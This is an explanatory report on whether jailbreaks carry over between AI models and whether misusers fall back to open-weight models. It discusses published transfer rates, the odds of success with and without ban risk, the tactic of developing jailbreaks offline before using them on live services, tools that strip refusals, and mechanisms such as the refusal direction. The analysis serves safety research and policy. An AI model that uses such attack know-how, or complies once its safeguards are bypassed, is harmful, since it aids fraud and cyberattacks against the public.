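# Whether attackers reuse jailbreaks across AI models, and open-weight models as a fallback for misuse

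## What do jailbreak reuse and fallback to open-weight models mean?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a fraudster's phone script as fluently as a cover letter. Developers try to prevent harmful uses with safeguards, but users have been finding ways past them since the early chatbots. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should make it refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works for many different harmful requests to the same model.

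Attackers can also choose between models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its output, so a person who has the weights has the model. The developer of a *closed model* keeps its weights, so everyone else uses the model through a service. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight model*.

The availability of other models can weaken a safeguard on any one model in two ways. A jailbreak written for one model may also work on another, and a person blocked by one company may switch to another company's model or to a downloaded copy that no company controls. These problems are easy to confuse because both involve a second model, but they need separate evidence.

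### Safeguards inside the model and around it

*Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Workers at the big AI companies instruct models when and how to say no, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The training stores this behavior in the model's weights. Trained models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

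*External safeguards* work outside the model. They include input and output filters, monitoring for abuse, and account bans. All of them require the company to control access to the model, since it can only filter traffic that passes through its own servers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the layered safeguards on a recent closed model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (programs that flag suspect text or activity), and runs slower offline detection behind both. On the company's own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattack help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when an attacker uses a given attack. For Astra it would be at most 8.5% on these tests, without counting the effect of the classifiers. Because OpenAI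 chose the tests, the figures are a better guide to the improvement between the two models than to how often a determined outsider would succeed. The layers also affect each other, since OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher risk.

An AI provider can refuse a single request, which the sender can retry a minute later, or ban the customer. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company investigates suspicious activity on Claude, bans the accounts involved and uses what it finds to improve its classifiers. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned over malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

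### What survives when a developer publishes the weights

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, sort defences by the stage at which they act: input filters, safety instructions from the operator, further training, intervention while the model generates its answer, and output filters. Only the training is stored in the model's weights. Whoever runs the model applies the other four, so a person who downloads a copy can leave them out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external safety tools "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model.

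Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself. They write that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply", and a small number of harmful training examples can undo it.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published on the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could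 train the refusals away and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives more lasting protection than teaching a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of such filtering, reports that methods applied after training struggle to suppress knowledge well enough that further training can't recover it. Tse and colleagues count filtering among the most durable defences available. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering but does not produce lasting safeguards against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing fraud, because writing a fraud script takes no specialist knowledge that a filter could remove.

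### The same model, downloaded or hosted

A model is "open-weight" if its developer has published the weights. Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through a *hosted service*, where a company runs the model on its own servers. The company can log and filter requests and ban users, even if the weights are public.

DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer of open-weight models, runs such a service. Its terms of use let it review users' behaviour by technical means, set up risk filters, suspend or close accounts and ban people from registering again. DeepSeek's (2025) terms for programmers who connect their own software to its models let it do so without prior notice. Other companies that host a developer's weights can keep similar powers. Databricks, an American data company, offers the Kimi models of the Chinese developer Moonshot and may cut off a customer immediately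 if it reasonably suspects a breach. These terms don't show how often the companies use their powers.

Some developers do not host their own open-weight models. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its gpt-oss models in ChatGPT or through its programming interface, so it has no user account to ban. Users must choose another host or supply the hardware themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A lone criminal "using a Chinese open-weight model" may well be doing so through an account on someone else's server, which the host could still ban.

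A model can also move from restricted access to open weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened a hosted service, and finally published the full weights. Until it published them, outsiders had to use GLM-5.3 as they would a closed model.

### Three ways round a safeguard

An attacker can change the input, the route of access, or the weights. Only a change of input is a jailbreak.

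Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T*, and sends the result, *P′* = *T*(*P*). The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares the response with *P*, so a model that plays along with a cover story but produces nothing useful to the attacker has not been jailbroken. The definition assumes the attacker cannot retrain the model.

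An attacker can change how they reach a model while using the same model and often the same request. They can open a new account, buy access from a reseller or steal a key, the string of characters that identifies a paying customer to the service. Google Cloud's threat researchers describe professional middleware, automated sign-ups and programs that cycle through accounts. *Account pooling*, the spreading of use over many accounts or keys, limits the effect of any one ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who took an AI key from a victim's systems and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gets an attacker past a ban, but the model can still refuse their requests. Jailbreaks are meant to overcome those refusals and don't help someone who has lost access.

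Changing the weights removes the model's refusals, so it answers harmful requests that are stated plainly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also lists a similar method, in which the user interferes with the model's internal state while it runs. Few people need to do this work, because one person can alter a model and upload it for everybody else. Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face, the main public library of models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count the models available, and it is much harder to find out how many people use them and for what. Some companies also let customers retrain closed models that the company hosts. Tse and colleagues note that such retraining can override a model's safeguards, though the company can still close the customer's account.

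Some attackers can misuse a model without any of the three. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes an operation called Bissa, whose operator used Claude through the ordinary commercial interface to troubleshoot and refine a system for stealing credentials. Check Point documented no jailbreak. The operation also collected keys for eight AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, probably so that later attacks would be traced to the keys' rightful owners.

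### Transfer, reuse and fallback

*Transfer* means that a jailbreak made for one model also works on another. Anyone with access to both models can test for it, not only criminals. Xu and colleagues measure transfer separately from the attack success rate, because a high rate on one model does not show how well the attack will work on another. Jailbreaks can also transfer from open-weight models to closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes the search harder. An open-weight model could therefore help an attacker commit a crime with a closed one.

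*Reuse* means that an attacker takes a jailbreak that worked on one model and tries it on another, whether or not it works there. If only researchers have tried a jailbreak on the second model, it has not been reused in this sense. To show reuse, an investigator has to find the same jailbreak in two places, for instance in the logs of two companies or in the attacker's own files.

*Fallback* means switching to another model because the first one refused or its provider closed the account. Criminals also use several models for ordinary reasons such as price and speed, so a gang's use of an open-weight model isn't enough to show fallback. An investigator also needs some sign that a refusal or a ban came first. The second model may be closed-weight too, and the switch doesn't have to involve a jailbreak if the new model answers the plain request.

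### An invented case

Suppose a man wants a script for phone calls in which he poses as a bank's security department. He asks a closed model, which declines because of its refusal training. He then jailbreaks the model by presenting the request as fiction, and it writes a script he can use. When he comes back for more, the company's monitoring flags the pattern and the company bans him. The jailbreak may still work, but he no longer has access to the model.

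Rather than open a second account under another name, which would change only his route of access, he signs up for the hosted service of a company that makes open-weight models and pastes in the same fictional framing. Switching models because of the ban is fallback, and pasting in the same framing is reuse. If the new model refuses, he has reused the jailbreak but it hasn't transferred. If the model writes the script, the jailbreak has apparently transferred, but he would also have to send the request without the framing to know whether the jailbreak made a difference, since a model with weak refusals might have answered anyway.

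After the second company bans him too, he downloads another open-weight model, in a version that someone else has altered so that it never refuses, and asks for the script directly. This is fallback again, but there is no jailbreak to reuse or transfer because the bypass is in the weights. He also has no account that a company could close.

If he had tried his fictional framing on both services on the first evening to see which wrote the better script, before either had refused it or banned him for it, that would have been reuse without fallback.

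Michigan Public reported a discussion of this last step on a cybercrime forum. One user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool that strips refusals from open-weight models. The exchange shows that criminals share this advice, but it doesn't show that anyone has made a scam call with an altered model.

Each company in the invented case sees only part of what happened. The first has a record of the refusal, the jailbreak and the ban, but of nothing after that. The second sees a new customer make a suspiciously polished request, and cannot know about the ban unless the first company shares it. The conversations with the downloaded copy stay on the man's own computer.

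## How often does a jailbreak made for one model work on another?

In tests published in 2026, the share of jailbreaks that also worked on a second model ranged from under 4% to almost 96%. The tests used different attacks and models, and they also calculated transfer rates differently, so two researchers with identical results can publish different rates.

### What a transfer rate counts

In a transfer test, a researcher develops a jailbreak against a source model, then sends the finished text unchanged to a target model. The researcher also needs a set of harmful requests and a judge to decide whether each answer fulfills the request. HarmBench, a widely used set, has 200 requests on subjects from hacking to harassment. The judge is usually another language model because there are too many answers for people to check. Xu and colleagues, for example, ran more than 48,000 attack attempts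 for their survey.

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 80 of 100 requests to model A. A researcher sends those 80 prompts to model B, and 18 of them also work there. The transfer rate is 18/80, or 22.5%.

Xu and colleagues instead send B all 100 prompts, including the 20 that failed on A. They define *cross-model transferability*, η, as the share of those 100 that succeed on B. If the 20 fail again, η is 18/100, or 18%. They also divide η by α, the attack success rate on the source model, A, to get a *transfer ratio*, γ = η/α. In this example, γ is 0.18/0.80 = 0.225, which matches the first figure.

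The match depends on those 20 prompts failing on both models, but prompts that fail on A sometimes work on B. If 6 of the 20 work on B, η rises to 24% and γ to 0.30, while the share of A's successes that carry over stays at 22.5%. All three numbers are correct, and papers call each of them "transfer".

### Requests the target would have answered anyway

So far the example assumes that B refuses every request made without a jailbreak. Suppose instead that B answers 8 of the 80 without one, and that these 8 are among the 18 successes. The jailbreak then made a difference on only 10 of the 72 requests that B would have refused, so the transfer rate falls from 22.5% to about 14%. If B would have answered all 18 without the jailbreak, the transfer rate is zero, though the raw figure is still 22.5%.

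In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) took one jailbreak prompt tuned for GPT-4o and tested it on six models with the 200 HarmBench requests in English.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain request | Harmful answers, with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (source) | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 47.5% |
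| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2% | 99.5% |

The prompt helped the attacker little or not at all on the two closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 12 of the 200 plain requests and none of the disguised ones, so the prompt left the attacker worse off. On the open-weight Qwen2.5 14B, the jailbreak accounts for almost all of the 99.5% success rate. The transfer ratio from GPT-4o to Qwen2.5 14B would be 6.6, but a ratio can be high simply because the attack was weak on its source model.

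These figures hold only for English. When the requests were in Chinese, the same method got Claude Sonnet 4 to give harmful answers to 45% of them.

The automated judge also adds error. Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels and found that the attack success rate from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, was about 8 percentage points off the rate from human labels. A language model that simply answered yes or no was almost 12 points off. Automated judges tend to react to surface cues, such as an eager opening sentence, and to misread harmful content inside fiction. For their own results, Xu and colleagues used two judges and had people settle the disagreements. A 4% transfer rate measured by a single automated judge may just reflect the judge's errors.

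### Thirteen attacks, one test

Xu and colleagues ran the same transfer test on 13 attacks. They built the prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and sent them to three target models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The table groups the results by attack family and gives a range for families with more than one attack.

| Attack family | Attacks | Average transfer success | Average transfer ratio |
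|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's output probabilities | 1 | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| Human-designed strategies, such as persuasion or a harmless-looking task | 4 | 11.4–35.8% | 0.42–2.62 |
| Conversations over several turns | 1 | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| Prompts that another language model writes and refines | 2 | 28.4–30.0% | 0.65–1.34 |
| Reordered or altered text | 2 | 4.1–22.9% | 0.42–1.32 |
| Gaps in a model's training, such as rare languages or ciphers | 2 | 3.7–19.2% | 0.14–0.95 |
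| Variations on ready-made templates | 1 | 7.8% | 0.31 |

The best attack averaged about 43%, and the mean of all 13 attacks is about 22%. The targets behind the 43% were all small or medium-sized open-weight models, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a leading closed model. Xu and colleagues also don't list a rate for plain requests alongside these figures, so it is unclear how many of the successes needed a jailbreak.

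Three attacks have an average ratio above 1. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source model is better defended than the target, because a prompt that fails on the source may still get past a weaker model. The attack with the highest ratio, 2.62, succeeded on only 11% of target requests. When run directly on the four source models, it succeeded on 2.5% of requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on 15.5% to 49.5% with the other three. One well-defended source can therefore raise the average ratio even when the attack does worse on the targets than on most of its sources.

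An attack method can also work on a new model even when the prompts it produced for another model usually fail there. The template attack succeeded on 52% of requests on average when researchers reran it against each of ten models, but its existing prompts worked on a new model only 8% of the time. For the multi-turn attack, the success rates were 61% when rerun and 31% when existing prompts were reused. The two sets of target models differ, so these gaps don't measure exactly how much success drops when prompts are reused, but an attacker who can rerun a method on each new model has less need for prompts that transfer.

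To see how evenly a method's success spreads over models, Xu and colleagues borrow an index that economists use for market concentration. If the attack success rates on *N* models are α₁ to α_N, they divide each by the total, square the shares and add them up:

CIPA = Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

With ten models, the index is 0.10 for an attack that does equally well on all of them and 1 for an attack that works on only one. The multi-turn attack scores 0.11. The probability-guided search, the most transferable attack in the table, scores 0.16, close to the 0.167 for an attack that works equally well on six models and fails completely on four. When rerun on each model, the search succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests with six of them: five open-weight models and the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. It succeeded on at most 5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max, which are all closed.

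One of those four results depended heavily on the choice of requests. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test with new requests that had little overlap with HarmBench, the rate on Qwen2.5-Max rose from 0% to 74%. The rates on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed.

Transfer rates are much higher when only prompts that succeeded against the source model are counted. *ICON* (2026) reports such rates for another multi-turn attack. Of the prompts that succeeded against Claude 4.5, 95.9% also worked on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4. Of those that succeeded against GPT-4o, 67.9% worked on Qwen-max. Counting only successful prompts explains some of the gap between 31% and 96%, because a prompt that works against a well-defended model is more effective than average. It can't explain the whole gap, because the attack and models differ from those of Xu and colleagues. The higher rate is still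 the relevant one for an attacker who has a working jailbreak and is deciding whether to try it on another model.

### From open-weight models to closed ones

For misuse, the most important case is transfer from an open-weight model, which an attacker can probe unobserved, to a closed one. This kind of transfer became famous in 2023 through *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou and colleagues. They used the weights of open models to compute suffixes, strings of text that follow a harmful request and make the model comply. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues recount that the same suffixes worked on closed models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. They also cite later work that disputes how well the suffixes transfer.

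Attackers can still use an open-weight model to develop attacks on closed ones, but after three years of refinement, a computed suffix works well mainly on an old model. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improves on the 2023 method and computes a single suffix on Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model. The suffix succeeds on 82% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, it succeeds more often than earlier suffixes, but the success rates remain low.

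*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 21% for attacks from open-weight to proprietary models. The study transferred a ranking of jailbreaks between models, rather than a jailbreak made on one of them. The researchers started with 70 known jailbreaks and an algorithm that learns by trial and error which of them work best on a given model. They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, then used the resulting ranking to pick jailbreaks for a different model.

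The ranking transferred well between open-weight models. Preferences learned on Llama 3.3 70B led to success rates of 83% to 91% on five smaller models. These rates are less striking given that the 15 open-weight models in the study answered an average of 44% of its 1,239 test requests without a jailbreak.

The 21% comes from a test that Shukla and colleagues call preliminary, run "at a very limited scale" on one proprietary model, xAI's Grok. They don't report the number of requests alongside the result, or how often Grok answered requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models often answered the requests in this set without one, so some of the 21% may not be due to the jailbreaks. The result shows that preferences learned on a small open-weight model can be of some use against a closed one, but the test is too limited to support a general rate for proprietary models.

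Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers in *JailBound*. They optimised attacks on a single open-weight model, Qwen2.5 14B, sent 169 of them to other models in each test, and used one automated judge for all the answers. On average, 21% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% against GPT-4.1 and 36% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averages for six open-weight models ranged from 41% to 61%. With 169 attacks per test, the margin of error is six or seven points either way, so the order of the three closed models is uncertain, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight models is too wide to be chance.

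Wu and colleagues also tested their starting prompts, which were already jailbreaks but had not been optimised. These succeeded on 16% to 35% of requests across the same six open-weight models. Optimising them on Qwen therefore raised the success rate on each model by 20 to 28 percentage points.

Each average combines two versions of the attack. One was designed for strong, stable success on the source model, and the other to find prompts near the point where that model switches between refusing and complying. The second version was usually less successful on the source model but transferred better to every target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 16% for the first.

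The judge in this study counted a wide range of answers as unsafe. Its published examples include a request about tax planning and a satire about social status, which are much less serious than a working cyberattack. The three closed models date from 2025. The 21% to 36% range is the best available estimate of how often jailbreaks made on an open-weight model work on closed models of that generation, across a broad mix of mild and serious requests.

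### Images transferred much worse than text

Many models now accept images along with text, and an attacker can compute an image that makes such a model comply with whatever harmful request is sent with the image. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether these images transfer between models, using more than 40 open-weight vision-language models. They first computed images against 30 models, one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for but had little or no effect on any other, even when the two models shared a language or vision component. They then made images that jailbroke eight models at once, but these failed on every model outside the group.

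The attack transferred only between nearly identical models. On models that began from identical components and differed only in some extra training data, it raised a score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score was about 87.5% on the model the attack was made for. On a later version of that model, which had three rounds of training instead of one, the score was about 40% with the attack and 30% without it, a gain of only about 10 percentage points.

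Schaeffer and colleagues did get strong transfer to most of the targets they tried when they attacked eight close relatives of a target together. This is of limited use against a closed model, because its close relatives are normally closed too. The researchers said that they had failed to find transferable images, not that none exist. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since reported strong transfer to other models from images computed on a single model.

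### A bare model and a live service

Most of these rates describe a bare model, meaning one run on a researcher's own machine without external safeguards. Someone attacking a commercial service also has to get past its external safeguards, and some attacks do that far better than others.

Xu and colleagues measured how much several defences reduce each attack's success rate. They calculated the relative reduction, ν = (α − α_d)/α, where α is the success rate without the defence and α_d is the rate with it. On two small open-weight models, using Llama Guard as a filter cut the success rate of the probability-guided search by more than 99%. It cut the multi-turn attack's success rate by only 21% on the first model and 52% on the second. For one of the attacks in which a language model refines the prompts, the reduction was 25% on the first model and zero on the second.

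If the same proportions held for transferred prompts, the filter would reduce the leading attack in the transfer table from 43% to under 0.5%, and the multi-turn attack from 31% to between 15% and 24%. The attack that transfers best to an unfiltered model could therefore be much less effective against a filtered service than one that transfers less well. These figures are only illustrative, because Xu and colleagues did not run the transfer test with filters in place.

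Tests through a company's API come closer to real conditions, but they measure the model's refusals together with any filters the company runs. Wu and colleagues list deployment-time filtering, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons for the lower rates on Claude, GPT and Gemini, but they did not separate these causes. Shukla and colleagues found that Grok's results varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day, so repeating the same test could give a different rate.

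Live services also change. Once a jailbreak is public, the provider can add it to a filter or train the next version against it. When Xu and colleagues trained two older models on the HarmBench requests, average attack success fell from 60% to 32%. It also fell by about 26 points on requests the models had not seen. A published transfer rate against a closed model describes the service on the day of the test, and an attacker who reads the paper six months later may face a quite different service.

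The laboratory rate is a much better estimate of how often an attacker would succeed with a downloaded model than with a hosted one, because no provider filters or patches the downloaded model.

### One attempt or many

A low transfer rate can understate the risk, because most of these figures describe a single attempt per request and attackers can try again. If an attacker has ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 10% chance of working on the target, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty jailbreaks, it is about 88%.

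Real attempts are correlated, partly because many jailbreaks are variants that exploit the same weakness, so a model that resists one will often resist similar ones. Some requests are also harder than others whatever the jailbreak. Suppose all ten jailbreaks work on the same 10% of requests and none works on the rest. Trying all ten then succeeds on 10% of requests, the same as trying one. In a milder case, no jailbreak works on half of the requests, and each has an independent 20% chance of working on any request in the other half. The average success rate per attempt is again 10%, but trying all ten succeeds on about 45% of requests.

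Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on whether repeating an attack helps. They generated ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions, using the same attack for all ten. With the probability-guided search, all ten prompts had the same result on 11 of the 12 questions, so there was little point in trying again after one failure. With one of the human-designed strategies, every question had both successes and failures, so an attacker who kept trying would have succeeded.

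Trying different jailbreaks helps more. When Shukla and colleagues allowed five jailbreaks per request instead of one, average success across their 15 open-weight models rose to as much as 97%. For some versions of their algorithm, success rose 36 percentage points over a single attempt. Nobody was monitoring these models, so up to four failed attempts could go unnoticed before one succeeded.

On a live service, each failed attempt leaves a record. Shukla and colleagues estimate that testing about 100 jailbreaks on 1,000 requests would take roughly 100,000 queries, and they note that this much traffic exposes the attacker to detection. The risk of a ban lowers the chance of success even over a few attempts. Suppose each jailbreak again has an independent 10% chance of working, but each failure carries a one-in-five chance that the provider closes the account. The chance of success within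 ten attempts then drops from 65% to about 34%. The one-in-five figure is invented, and pooling accounts would reduce the effect, but any risk of a ban makes later attempts less valuable because the attacker may never get to make them.

Transfer lets an attacker avoid part of that risk. The attacker can do most of the trial and error on a downloaded model, where failed attempts use only computing time, and then try only the jailbreaks that worked there on the live service. Even a modest transfer rate helps, since a jailbreak that works on one closed-model request in five needs few attempts that the provider can see. The Grok test was a small trial of this approach, in which Shukla and colleagues did their learning on Llama 3.1 8B and used only the resulting preferences on the live service.

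## Why do some jailbreaks carry over while others fail?

Someone who develops jailbreaks on a downloaded model would like to know in advance which ones will work on a closed model, and so would the closed model's developer. Researchers have studied how models process prompts internally, and their findings partly explain why only some jailbreaks transfer.

### Comparing the insides of two models

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). The lists pass through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts a token's list based on the tokens before it. By the late layers, the last token's list contains information about the whole prompt. This list is the model's *internal representation* of the prompt.

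It makes no sense to compare two models' lists number by number. The lists often differ in length, and even when they don't, the 300th number in one model need not have anything to do with the 300th in the other. Researchers can instead compare which prompts each model places close together. Suppose two models process the same 10,000 prompts, one of which asks for a pancake recipe. For each model, a researcher finds the 100 prompts whose representations are nearest to the recipe's. If 50 prompts are on both lists, the lists contain 150 different prompts between them, and the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Pooling the neighbours of all 10,000 prompts gives the similarity score:

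s = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

G₁ and G₂ are the sets of all neighbour pairs in the two models. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of one model's representations together would not change the score, because every prompt would keep the same neighbours.

### Similar models and strong jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), Angell, Brinkmann and He used this score to study transfer between 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. An earlier version of the paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the experiment in detail. All 10,000 prompts behind the similarity score were harmless, so two models could not score as similar merely because they refused the same things.

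The researchers applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, more than two million in all. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's *strength* on the source model was the average score of its ten answers. The prompt succeeded on the target model if at least one of its ten answers there scored 0.5 or higher.

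When a model answered the same prompt ten times, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest for nearly one prompt in five. A test that collects only one answer per prompt can therefore record a failed transfer by chance, even if the jailbreak sometimes works on that model.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. Guessing would give 0.5. Strength always predicted success well when the two models had very similar representations. Results varied among dissimilar pairs, some of which also had good transfer. The relationship was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

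The study is better evidence about which jailbreaks transfer than about how many do, because the AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks work on the target. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts succeeded on the target and those 50 were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be perfect.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, found a related pattern without examining the models' internals. They compared the answers of 82 models from 24 providers, including closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models that gave similar answers tended to be about equally easy to jailbreak, and answers to harmless questions predicted this about as well as answers to harmful ones. In most of the tests, similar answers predicted it better than having the same provider did. This is weaker evidence about transfer,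 because two models can be equally easy to jailbreak but vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

### Making two models more alike

These correlations don't show whether similarity causes transfer. Two Llama models have similar representations, but they may also share training data and safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made pairs of models more alike and checked whether transfer rose. They used *distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher).

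The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and the researchers trained the student on its answers. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals, because further training on harmless material alone tends to make a model refuse less often. They never sent the teacher a harmful request during this training.

They did this with three pairs of models, each drawn from two different families. In the largest pair, with Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In terms of the pancake recipe example, the two models went from sharing about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours to about 59. The score rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

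The researchers then tried the jailbreaks that were strong on the student against the teacher. In all three pairs, transfer was higher after distillation than before. The teacher had not changed, so the 10,329 existing prompts were no more effective against it, but results on the student had become a better predictor of which ones would work. New adversarial suffixes (the strings of text that Zou and colleagues made famous), however, worked better on the teacher when the researchers computed them on the distilled student instead of the original.

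In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the gain for existing prompts as somewhat marginal, though larger for the larger models. For the new suffixes, the relative gain was small in the smallest pair and around 50% or more in the others. These results are good evidence that similarity can raise transfer, but they cover only three model pairs, one training recipe and one way of computing suffixes, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

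### Personas and ciphers

The 33 jailbreaks included persona-style prompts, which give the model a role or the request a respectable-sounding purpose, and ciphers, which disguise the words with an encoding or altered spelling. Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. They suggest that a prompt in ordinary language exploits what models have in common, while a cipher depends on quirks of one model.

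A cipher must disguise a request well enough to avoid a refusal, but the model must still be able to read it. In an example from Angell, a model misread a disguised request and offered harmless general advice, so the attacker gained nothing even though the model had not refused. A cipher that one model can read may be unreadable to another, whereas any capable chatbot can follow a story or an appeal to authority. Consistent with this, attacks based on rare languages or ciphers generally did worse in transfer tests by Xu and colleagues than persuasion and other human-designed strategies.

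Some personas are just as model-specific, though. According to Angell, one of the best-known persona jailbreaks worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models and was weak on the rest. Models can understand a request written in ordinary language, but whether they refuse it still depends on their training.

### How a suffix suppresses refusal

Computed suffixes look like gibberish, so when they sometimes transfer, it can't be because they use ordinary language. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) looks for an explanation in a part of the model's representation connected with refusal.

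Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had identified this part, the *refusal direction*. To find it, researchers average a model's representations of many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The further a prompt's representation *a* lies along *v*, the more strongly the model registers it as something to refuse. Adding a suffix changes the representation to *a′*. Ball and colleagues call the resulting drop along the refusal direction the *suffix push*:

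push = a·v − a′·v

They also measured how far each suffix moved the representation in all other directions, and how far along *v* the request lay to begin with. They computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open-weight models, 100 for each of 100 harmful questions, and tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

A larger push was associated with more success on all four models. Considered on its own, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. Movement in other directions mattered less and sometimes reduced success once push was taken into account. Similarity in subject between the question a suffix was made for and the one it was tried on explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

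Most of this concerns transfer between requests to a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes computed on Llama 3.2 1B, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to analyse.

To test whether the push causes success, the researchers made the method that computes suffixes favour a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the two strongest settings lowered it. Rewording requests to lie less far along the refusal direction also helped only slightly. The push is a good sign of a successful suffix, but aiming for it directly has so far brought small gains. These experiments did not measure success on a second model either.

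Other kinds of jailbreak may work similarly. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, reports that a correction derived from one class of jailbreaks also weakened jailbreaks from very different classes. It also reports that effective jailbreaks made the model register the request as less harmful. Angell is more doubtful, suggesting that interference with the refusal direction fits computed suffixes well but that personas may work by another mechanism.

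### Attacks on the input and attacks on the representation

In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, images computed to jailbreak one model rarely worked on a second. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute this to where the attack enters the model. An attacker can change either the input, which every model receives in the same form, or the internal representation, which differs between models.

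If two visitors have maps of the same town, but one map is printed at an odd angle, both can follow the instruction "Walk to the station", while "Move three centimetres up the page" works only for the visitor whose map it was written for.

Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model that computes its output from a representation φ(x) and a set of weights w:

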